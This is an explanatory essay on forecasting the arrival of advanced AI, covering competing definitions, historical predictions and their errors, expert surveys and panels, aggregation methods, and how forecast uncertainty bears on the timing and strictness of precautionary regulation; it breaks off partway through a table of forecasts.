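# Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, and how cautious to be while the date is uncertain

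## What is being forecast, and what precaution means

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. The better ones give a probability for each date instead of naming a single year. Governments and AI companies need them because safety rules have to be ready before the systems they govern, and nobody knows when those systems will arrive.

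Rules are slow to take effect because a legislature must draft and pass the law, an agency must find people who can enforce it, and companies must change what they do. A rule's lead time is the time from the decision to make it to the day it takes effect in practice. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that follow a worker from job to job take "years of legislative and administrative work" to set up. A government that starts only once layoffs are visible will be too late to help the first workers who lose their jobs.

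If a rule has to work by year T and its lead time is L years, the decision has to come by T − L. With a lead time of four years, a rule that must work by 2030 needs a decision by 2026, while one that must work by 2050 can wait until 2046. But T is unknown, and estimating it too early or too late has serious consequences.

A late rule leaves dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards. Sarma and colleagues also expect "regulatory chaos" if transformative systems arrive and nobody has prepared. But a rule that comes too early or asks too much also does harm. Large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups can, open-source developers may be shut out, and a clumsy rule will block some defensive uses. It may also deter researchers from starting some projects, and nobody can count how many. In a survey of 350 foreign policy experts that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR)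 published in July 2026, almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. Almost all also agreed that the future capabilities of the most advanced systems are highly uncertain.

### AGI, HLMI and transformative AI

Forecasters mostly use one of three terms for what they are forecasting. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues adopt roughly this definition, which resembles the one in OpenAI's charter, and they concede that it leaves open which tasks count and how much is "most".

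The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except in jobs such as jury service, where being human is the qualification. This is a much higher bar than AGI. A machine that did all of a lawyer's work superbly but at twice the lawyer's fee would not meet it. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for something a good deal easier, machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

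Transformative AI is AI whose effects change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the term in 2016, used it to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers have often quantified this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Unlike AGI and HLMI, which are defined by what machines can do, transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. A system that automated scientific research and little else might therefore be transformative without being general, and an AGI that was never used outside the laboratory might change very little beyond it.

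None of the three marks the point where danger begins. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of general intelligence could pose serious risks in hacking, biological research or persuasion. For this reason, several leading AI companies tie their safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities. A safety rule may therefore have to be ready before any of the headline forecast dates.

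### Three stages, each with its own date

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people tend to treat as one. The first is the existence of a capability, when a system can first do a task, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability becomes part of products or workflows that many people use. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

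Each event has its own date because different things delay it. The first depends on research, money and computing power. It may also be hard to date, since tests establish narrow skills more easily than broad competence in the real world. Deployment depends on price and reliability, and on whether the law and the developer's own strategy allow a release. Transformation depends on firms and public bodies, which have to reorganise their work around the new tool before it makes much difference. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

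AI may not take as long as electricity did. A company can distribute software over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable systems might also help speed up their own adoption. But the gaps between stages can be large, as they were with electricity, so a forecast for one stage is a poor substitute for a forecast of another. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist expects AGI by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

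Which date matters depends on the rule. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a worry from the day it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it, so a security rule has to be in place by the first date. Support for displaced workers can be timed to the third date, but it takes time to set up, so preparation has to start well before then.

### How much the definition matters

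Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how advanced AI is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents answered a question about HLMI, and their 1,714 usable forecasts, when combined, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Another question, with 774 forecasts, concerned the "full automation of labour", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of that by 2116.

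The two milestones are 69 years apart, though they look nearly identical. An occupation is, on the natural reading, a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the second milestone should not come later than the first. The difference between capability and deployment does not explain the gap, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

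The gap also appeared in the 2016 round of the survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). That round used the same core definition of HLMI, and its two medians were 75 years apart, compared with 104 years in 2022.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question also followed questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and thinking through concrete cases may have made people more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same paper, adds two more possibilities. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have answered about adoption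 despite the instruction not to. That mistake is easy to make, and the RAND review makes it when it describes full automation of labour as a milestone that requires economic deployment.

Whatever the cause, anyone who quotes one of these dates without the other is making a choice for the reader. With a lead time of four years, a planner who works to the median for HLMI has until 2043 to decide, and a planner who works to the median for full automation has until 2112. At the 10% mark the two forecasts are much closer, 2027 and 2037, and on the same lead time the first of those deadlines passed in 2023. AI Impacts, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, proposes to treat tasks and occupations together and to report two points in place of a median: a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This is less quotable, but it keeps the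 width of the forecast in view. (AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has since released a 2024 round under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.)

More recent forecasts use other definitions. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its standing group of experts and proven forecasters about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The two medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates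 the forecast by leaving out the condition.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, forecasts an earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly due to definitions, since the first milestone concerns one occupation inside a single company and the second concerns nearly all office work, on sale at a reasonable price. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and definitions can't reconcile that with a median of 2050. They were writing six months later, with new evidence that AI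 was speeding up AI research, but this probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

How to act on such forecasts depends on what kind of ignorance they reflect. A household insuring against fire faces a risk in the strict sense, meaning that the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. The insurer knows them from records of many similar houses. If one in a thousand burns down each year and rebuilding costs £300,000, the average cost is £300 per house per year, and the insurer bases the premium on that figure. It can then check its odds against the next year's claims.

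An eighteen-year-old choosing a profession is in a different position. A parent, a teacher and an economist may disagree about whether accountancy will still pay well in thirty years because they have different ideas of what drives the demand for accountants. No table of past cases will settle the matter before the student has to choose. This is deep uncertainty, a situation in which informed people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of what may happen. The student can still choose sensibly, for example by taking a degree that leaves several careers open or by planning to reconsider after two years.

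"A 50% chance by 2047" is worded like the insurer's odds, but it is closer to the advice about accountancy. AGI has never arrived before, so there is no record of arrivals from which to calculate a rate. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the date. In the researcher surveys, changing the question can move the answer by two generations.

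Some guesses are still better than others. Sarma and colleagues rate the trends in computing power and investment, which are inputs to a timeline, as fairly robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones.

### Timing and strictness

Precautionary governance means rules or commitments, including voluntary ones by companies, that guard against a serious harm before there is proof that it will occur. The term is broader than the precautionary principle, which is one disputed rule for deciding when to take such steps.

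Precautions vary in timing and strictness. Timing is the date a rule takes effect, and strictness is how much the rule forbids or costs to follow. A lenient rule might only require developers to report their largest projects to a regulator. A stricter one might require their models to pass safety tests before release, and the strictest would be a ban. Timing and strictness can be chosen independently. A government could require reports or impose a ban starting next year, or it could wait for an accident before doing either.

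Arguments about precaution often treat how early to act and how strict to be as one question. Sarma and colleagues describe a common case for planning around short timelines: if transformative AI turns out to be decades away, early movers will only have paid sooner for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway. They also describe the objections, which are the burdens of premature regulation and the worry that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any expense. Because the case for acting early assumes light measures and the objections are mostly about strict ones, someone could accept both and start at once with modest rules.

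Adopting only light measures, such as a duty to file reports, would not end the dispute. If the forecasts that advanced AI will arrive in 2027 are right, those measures may be the only ones in force when much stronger ones were necessary. If the forecasts are wrong, even light measures will have taken money and skilled people away from present problems. Opponents may also reasonably doubt that light rules will stay light. A better estimate of the date would settle only part of these disagreements, which are about how strict to be and how fast to change course.

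Setting a precautionary policy when the date is unknown takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to judge how predictable the arrival of advanced AI is, since that limits how far any forecast can be relied on. The second is to gather forecasts from experts, measured trends and economics, and combine them into one probability for each date. The third is to choose a decision rule for when the probabilities are unreliable, and apply it first to the timing of the precaution and then to its strictness. The last is to set triggers in advance, which are observable events or measurements that lead decision-makers to tighten, relax or review the policy as the evidence changes.

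## Why the arrival of machine intelligence is hard to predict

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the field began in the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. This record of predictions is the most direct evidence of how well anyone can forecast the arrival of machine intelligence. However, the record is smaller than people tend to think, and the best-known analysis of it contains a serious error.

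### The early predictions

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues wanted ten people to spend two months on machines that could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these by the end of the summer of 1956. They thought their own inability to write good enough programs was a bigger obstacle than the computers' low speed and small memories.

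The Dartmouth plan was expert opinion by any standard of the time. As Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), its four organisers included the founder of information theory and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer, and the plan split the problem into sensible parts. It was still far too optimistic. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, so it seemed natural that they would soon manage what any child can, such as following a conversation. That turned out to be far harder, and machines became fluent in ordinary language more than sixty years later. They did so on vastly larger computers, using a method the plan had listed, the neural network (a program loosely modelled on brain cells).

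In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) calls both men "extremely well-informed". A computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted.

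In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original text and found that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, especially in rough physical surroundings or face to face with customers, because machines would have a bigger advantage elsewhere. This context softens Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one, which was wrong by decades.

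Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. He may never have said this, since he denied it when the article came out, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machine intelligence would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years.

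Some researchers were less optimistic. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications gave no date, and that sceptics may have had less reason to give one. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. The larger group was right, though "more than fifty years" is a wide range.

The sharpest critic was an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for RAND, he described how work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case begun with an early success and then run into unexpected difficulties. Simon and Newell's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and no program could yet play even amateur chess. Dreyfus thought computers lacked basic human ways of handling information,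 such as a tolerance for ambiguity and a sense of which details matter.

AI researchers did not take Dreyfus's criticism well. A draft reply by Seymour Papert of MIT, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a chapter headed "Liars?" on the charges against Simon. But Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of the 1960s, and for the right reasons, as do Armstrong and colleagues. Dreyfus's mistake was to treat the delay as a limit of digital computers. He wrote that major progress on the harder problems would have to wait for a completely different kind of computer, but that progress came on digital computers.

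### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

A few famous cases can't show how well forecasters do in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had collected. Ninety-five gave a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the named year if the predictor gave it a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. If someone had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without correcting it. He had to use judgement for phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline.

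The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The paper sorted the predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. In both groups, the most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, with 21 expert and 13 non-expert predictions in that range. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The data gave little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions for which the person's lifespan could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of their expected death.

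The cynical explanation for why forecasts cluster around twenty years is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important and late enough that nobody will check. An early comment on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by a co-founder of MIRI, suggests a more innocent explanation. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one should expect to wait twenty more rolls, however many they have already made. Similarly, if AI had a constant hazard rate of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it had not yet arrived, an honest forecaster would keep saying "twenty years, on average" until it came. But this explanation becomes less plausible the longer AI takes to arrive. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1956 to 2012 without AI is 0.95<sup>56</sup>, or about 6%, so by 2012 anyone who had started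 with 5% should have suspected that the figure was too high.

The sample of forecasts is also a problem. When Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the collection, about 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) adds that people who think AI is near are probably more likely to publish a prediction.

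The paper's most striking claim was that the experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace, who also led the researcher surveys, found that this comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. In the public dataset, 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", but the label described how the predictor had arrived at the date. No column recorded whether the predictor was an expert. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, as Marcus Hutter did, while the journalist who wrote the *Life* article counted as an expert. Five people, including Good, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field.

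| Predictor | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These groups look fairly different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The new figures don't show whether experts are more accurate. Human-level AI had not arrived, so nobody could score the forecasts that were still open, and the original comparison tested only whether the dates looked alike. In the 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues still repeat the finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", ten years after Grace corrected it. Their low rating of specific dates has other support, such as the lack of any track record.

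Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts, and the spreadsheet error does not affect these. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right. Someone who predicts AGI gets no feedback until it arrives and has no earlier arrivals to practise on. There is also no agreed way to break the problem into parts, because nobody has a list of the remaining steps.

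Forecasters can make the task easier by building a model or making interim predictions they can check, but a surprising number of those in the database relied on intuition. Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated trends in computing power, did better than many would expect. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to judge his 1999 predictions for 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". The researchers considered this impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Kurzweil himself judged 102 out of 108 to be correct, which suggests that he was learning little from his mistakes.

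### Later, earlier or only less certain?

There are several other proposed explanations for why the date is so uncertain. They differ in what they imply about timing, though people often take them as reasons to expect a long wait.

The arrival of AGI is hard to predict partly because it may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which can be done with money and hard work and is fairly easy to schedule, from insight, which is not. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. MIRI recounts that in the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that all of them would probably live to see it proved, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof of a fact about the number √2<sup>√2</sup>. He had the order backwards. The proof about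 √2<sup>√2</sup> came within a few years, and Fermat's theorem was proved in 1994, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open.

If AGI still needs insights, a forecast that counts only money and computing power will be too early. But insights can also come sooner than insiders expect. Yudkowsky's examples are Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew in 1903, and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible and produced one three years later. Yudkowsky chose these cases to support his argument, and he grants that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. Still, the cases show that not knowing how to build something is weak evidence that it is far away. AI may now also supply some of the missing insights. Considering the need for insight therefore makes a forecast later if it had ignored that need,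 and otherwise makes it less certain.

Parts of AI have been quite predictable. In 1989, 43 participants in the world computer chess championship guessed when a program would beat the human champion. Thirteen guessed too early, 28 guessed too late, one said never and one got the right year. People who extended the trend in chess ratings were almost exactly right. People who forecast AGI from computing power in effect assume that it will be like chess, and Armstrong and Sotala reply that these forecasters have to show that no new insight is necessary.

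Machines' uneven ability is a better argument for expecting AGI later, at least under demanding definitions. If AGI means the ability to do every task, it arrives only when machines master the last one, and we can infer little from their success at the others about how long that will take. Sarma and colleagues note that a system ahead of people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. In 1976, Good wrongly predicted that a grandmaster-level chess program would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines. Yudkowsky thinks such mistakes are to be expected, because the first impressive things machines do tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

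However, uneven progress across abilities does not delay the dangers that come before AGI, and it may make the arrival of AGI more abrupt. Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that by the time the last ability reaches human level, the earlier ones will probably be well beyond it. The first general system may therefore be far more capable than a person in most respects from the start.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, are another source of error. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86% in 2023, and later models scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to be much use in comparing them. A benchmark that has saturated in this way hides further progress. Scores can also overstate the ability of a system that saw the questions in training. Researchers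 found signs of this in MMLU, where GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time. Saturation can make AI look further from human level than it is, and leaked questions can make it look closer, so together they make the date less certain. However, when systems master within months a test that its makers expected to last for years, progress has been faster than the makers forecast.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry came to use "Moore's law" as a baseline for its research plans, and companies feared falling behind if they did not keep up with it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In this case, the forecast's influence made progress in chips easier to predict.

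Forecasts about AI can hasten or delay its arrival. Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts to hasten it by attracting money and talent, but such forecasts may also prompt regulation that delays it. Disappointment with progress can delay it too. According to Muehlhauser's history, the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a 1966 report that there was no immediate prospect of it for general scientific text. In Britain, the Lighthill report of about 1973 led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. A forecast that AI will arrive soon probably brings it closer for as long as investors believe the forecast. Such a forecast is also harder to score, because if it persuades governments to slow AI down, it will look like a failed prediction.

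Yudkowsky's main argument is that AGI will have no equivalent of a fire alarm, and that every sign that it is near will be open to dispute until it exists. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but people respond to it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

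Yudkowsky's argument that there will probably be no agreed warning before AGI has held up so far. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists playing chess, playing Go and passing the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) among the signs that people once proposed. Machines have done all three without general agreement that AGI was close. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined future sceptics objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and informed forecasters' estimates still differ by decades. One reader replied that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so even a fairly arbitrary sign might work if everyone had agreed on it and trained for it beforehand. That may be so, but nobody has done it for AGI. Yudkowsky's argument means that the lack of an agreed warning is a poor reason to think there is plenty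 of time, because there would probably be no such warning even if AGI were a year away. The argument gives no reason to expect AGI sooner or later.

### A wider range in both directions

The difficulty of predicting when AGI will arrive does not mean that it is a long way off. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI is equally likely to take 15, 20 or 25 years, and then learns that such forecasts are much less reliable than they seem. A forecast that took this into account might give equal chances to 2, 20 and 80 years. The median is still 20 years, but the average wait rises from 20 years to 34, because AGI could arrive any number of years after the forecast date but no earlier than today. The chance that AGI arrives within five years also rises, from zero to one in three.

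The same reasoning counts against confident short timelines. Past forecasts have erred in both directions. Simon and Minsky were far too early, most of the chess participants were too late, and many forecasts underestimated the speed of more recent progress. In 2013 MIRI suggested that nobody should be 70% confident that AI would come within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. Accepting both limits meant leaving more than a 30% chance that it would come after 2043 and more than a 30% chance that it would come before 2113. Evidence since then may justify a narrower range.

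Anyone arguing that AGI is far off needs a specific reason, such as an ability that machines lack and grounds for thinking it will take decades to build. Dreyfus gave good reasons of roughly this kind in 1965, but he overestimated how much they ruled out.

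## Asking experts and forecasters, and scoring their answers

Armstrong and Sotala's database contains individual predictions that people chose to make in public. Survey organisers can ask many people the same question, including people who would never have published a date, and repeat it later to see whether opinion has changed. But combining thousands of answers into one forecast requires several choices, some of which change the result by decades.

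### From answers to a curve

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone they saw. Grace and colleagues asked half of them how many years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

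People who filled in years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while people who filled in probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34, even though both versions of the question ask for points on the same curve. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

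Estimates of very small probabilities can depend even more on the question's format. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. This is an extreme case, but timeline forecasts also assign small probabilities to the earliest dates.

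Each respondent's answers gave only three points, so Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to them. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, which can match two points exactly but often misses the third. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the data for AI Impacts, describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve implied 99.98%, which changes the odds from nine to one to several thousand to one. Even so, the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points.

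The method of combining the curves matters much more. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. If three people give 1%, 5% and 90% for some year, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. The real answers were often this lopsided. Among respondents who estimated the chance of full automation of labour within ten years, the median answer was 0% and the mean was 6%.

A mean keeps the views of the minority who expect AI very early and, for later dates, of those who doubt it will come at all. A median drops both and gives a narrower forecast. When Adamczewski used medians and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, the date by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving became 2073.

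Other ways of combining the answers also have problems. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few enormous answers dominate the result. The mean time until a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to confident answers. If one person says 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, but the geometric method's result falls from 3.2% to 1%. That method doesn't work for this survey because a single curve at 0% makes the whole result zero.

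Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. For planning precautions, the mean seems safer, because a safety rule has to work even if advanced AI arrives early, and taking the median can discard a minority's warning entirely. This holds only if the minority gave the question some thought.

The respondents disagree more than any single curve can show. When they were asked, in effect, how likely it is that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048, the middle half gave answers ranging from 1% to 60%. They seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

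### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. The 50% date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the 10% date for HLMI also moved from 2029 to 2027, and the 50% date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those two surveys. AI Impacts had also started inviting researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect.

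The forecasts for specific abilities changed far less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the HLMI date moved by thirteen years while the task dates moved by an average of one, so respondents probably don't work out the HLMI date from their forecasts for specific tasks.

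A common objection to expert surveys, which Sarma and colleagues list among their weaknesses, is that the people who answer are the ones most excited about AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that her team wrote to about 20,000 authors, paid them to answer and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Fifteen per cent took part. The clearest bias the team found would make the survey's dates later, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer and expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest. A bigger problem than the sample is probably that the respondents are experts in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting it. Grace calls their dates "rough estimates". She defends asking them anyway because policy always rests on somebody's guess about the future, and many informed guesses are often better than one that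 nobody has stated.

The fourth round took place in December 2024 and drew 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts released the results in September 2026 and summed up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By then the answers were 21 months old, and at least one milestone, solving a major open problem in mathematics, had already been reached almost three decades before the forecast date.

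### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of this delay by questioning the same people every month. The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. LEAP also questions 60 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

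In the spring 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the condition, those chances fall to about 20% and 60%, and the experts reach even odds of AGI in about 2057.

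The panel has also come to expect larger effects from AI. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

For some of its questions, LEAP has panellists predict how the panel will later vote. The institute wants to reward accuracy, but no official statistic measures a vague outcome such as "rapid progress", so it uses the vote as the answer. In the first wave, each panellist estimated what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

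Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and another who is 99% sure of it will both answer 30%. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote may also give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. One of the report's authors at first defended the wording, arguing that crowds are good at predicting their own later judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in December 2025, and its *Introducing LEAP* includes a note crediting the blogger titotal with a full account of the error.

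Critics also disliked the scenarios because even the "slow" one had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and panellists could not choose anything slower. The author replied that they were picking the closest match, so "slow" also covered worlds with less progress.

The AGI question asks directly for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so it avoids the mistake about votes. But this makes the forecast partly about the panel. If Yudkowsky is right that people will dispute every sign of AGI, most panellists may not agree until some time after the system exists, and a safety rule timed to 2050 would come too late even if the forecast was exactly right.

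### How the forecasts have done

A forecast such as "7% by the end of 2027" is rarely just right or wrong, so forecasters score it by how far it was from what happened. The Brier score, a common measure, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability. If the event happens, a forecast of 7% receives a penalty of (1 − 0.07)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.86, and a forecast of 50% receives 0.25. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so a single bad score proves little and a fair test needs many questions.

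From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the shorter-range questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that they did so on all three of the benchmarks it names: MMLU, a mathematics test called MATH and a reading test called QuALITY.

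More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed eighteen months of predictions, including those he made as a LEAP panel member. The table adds two results from LEAP's reports.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
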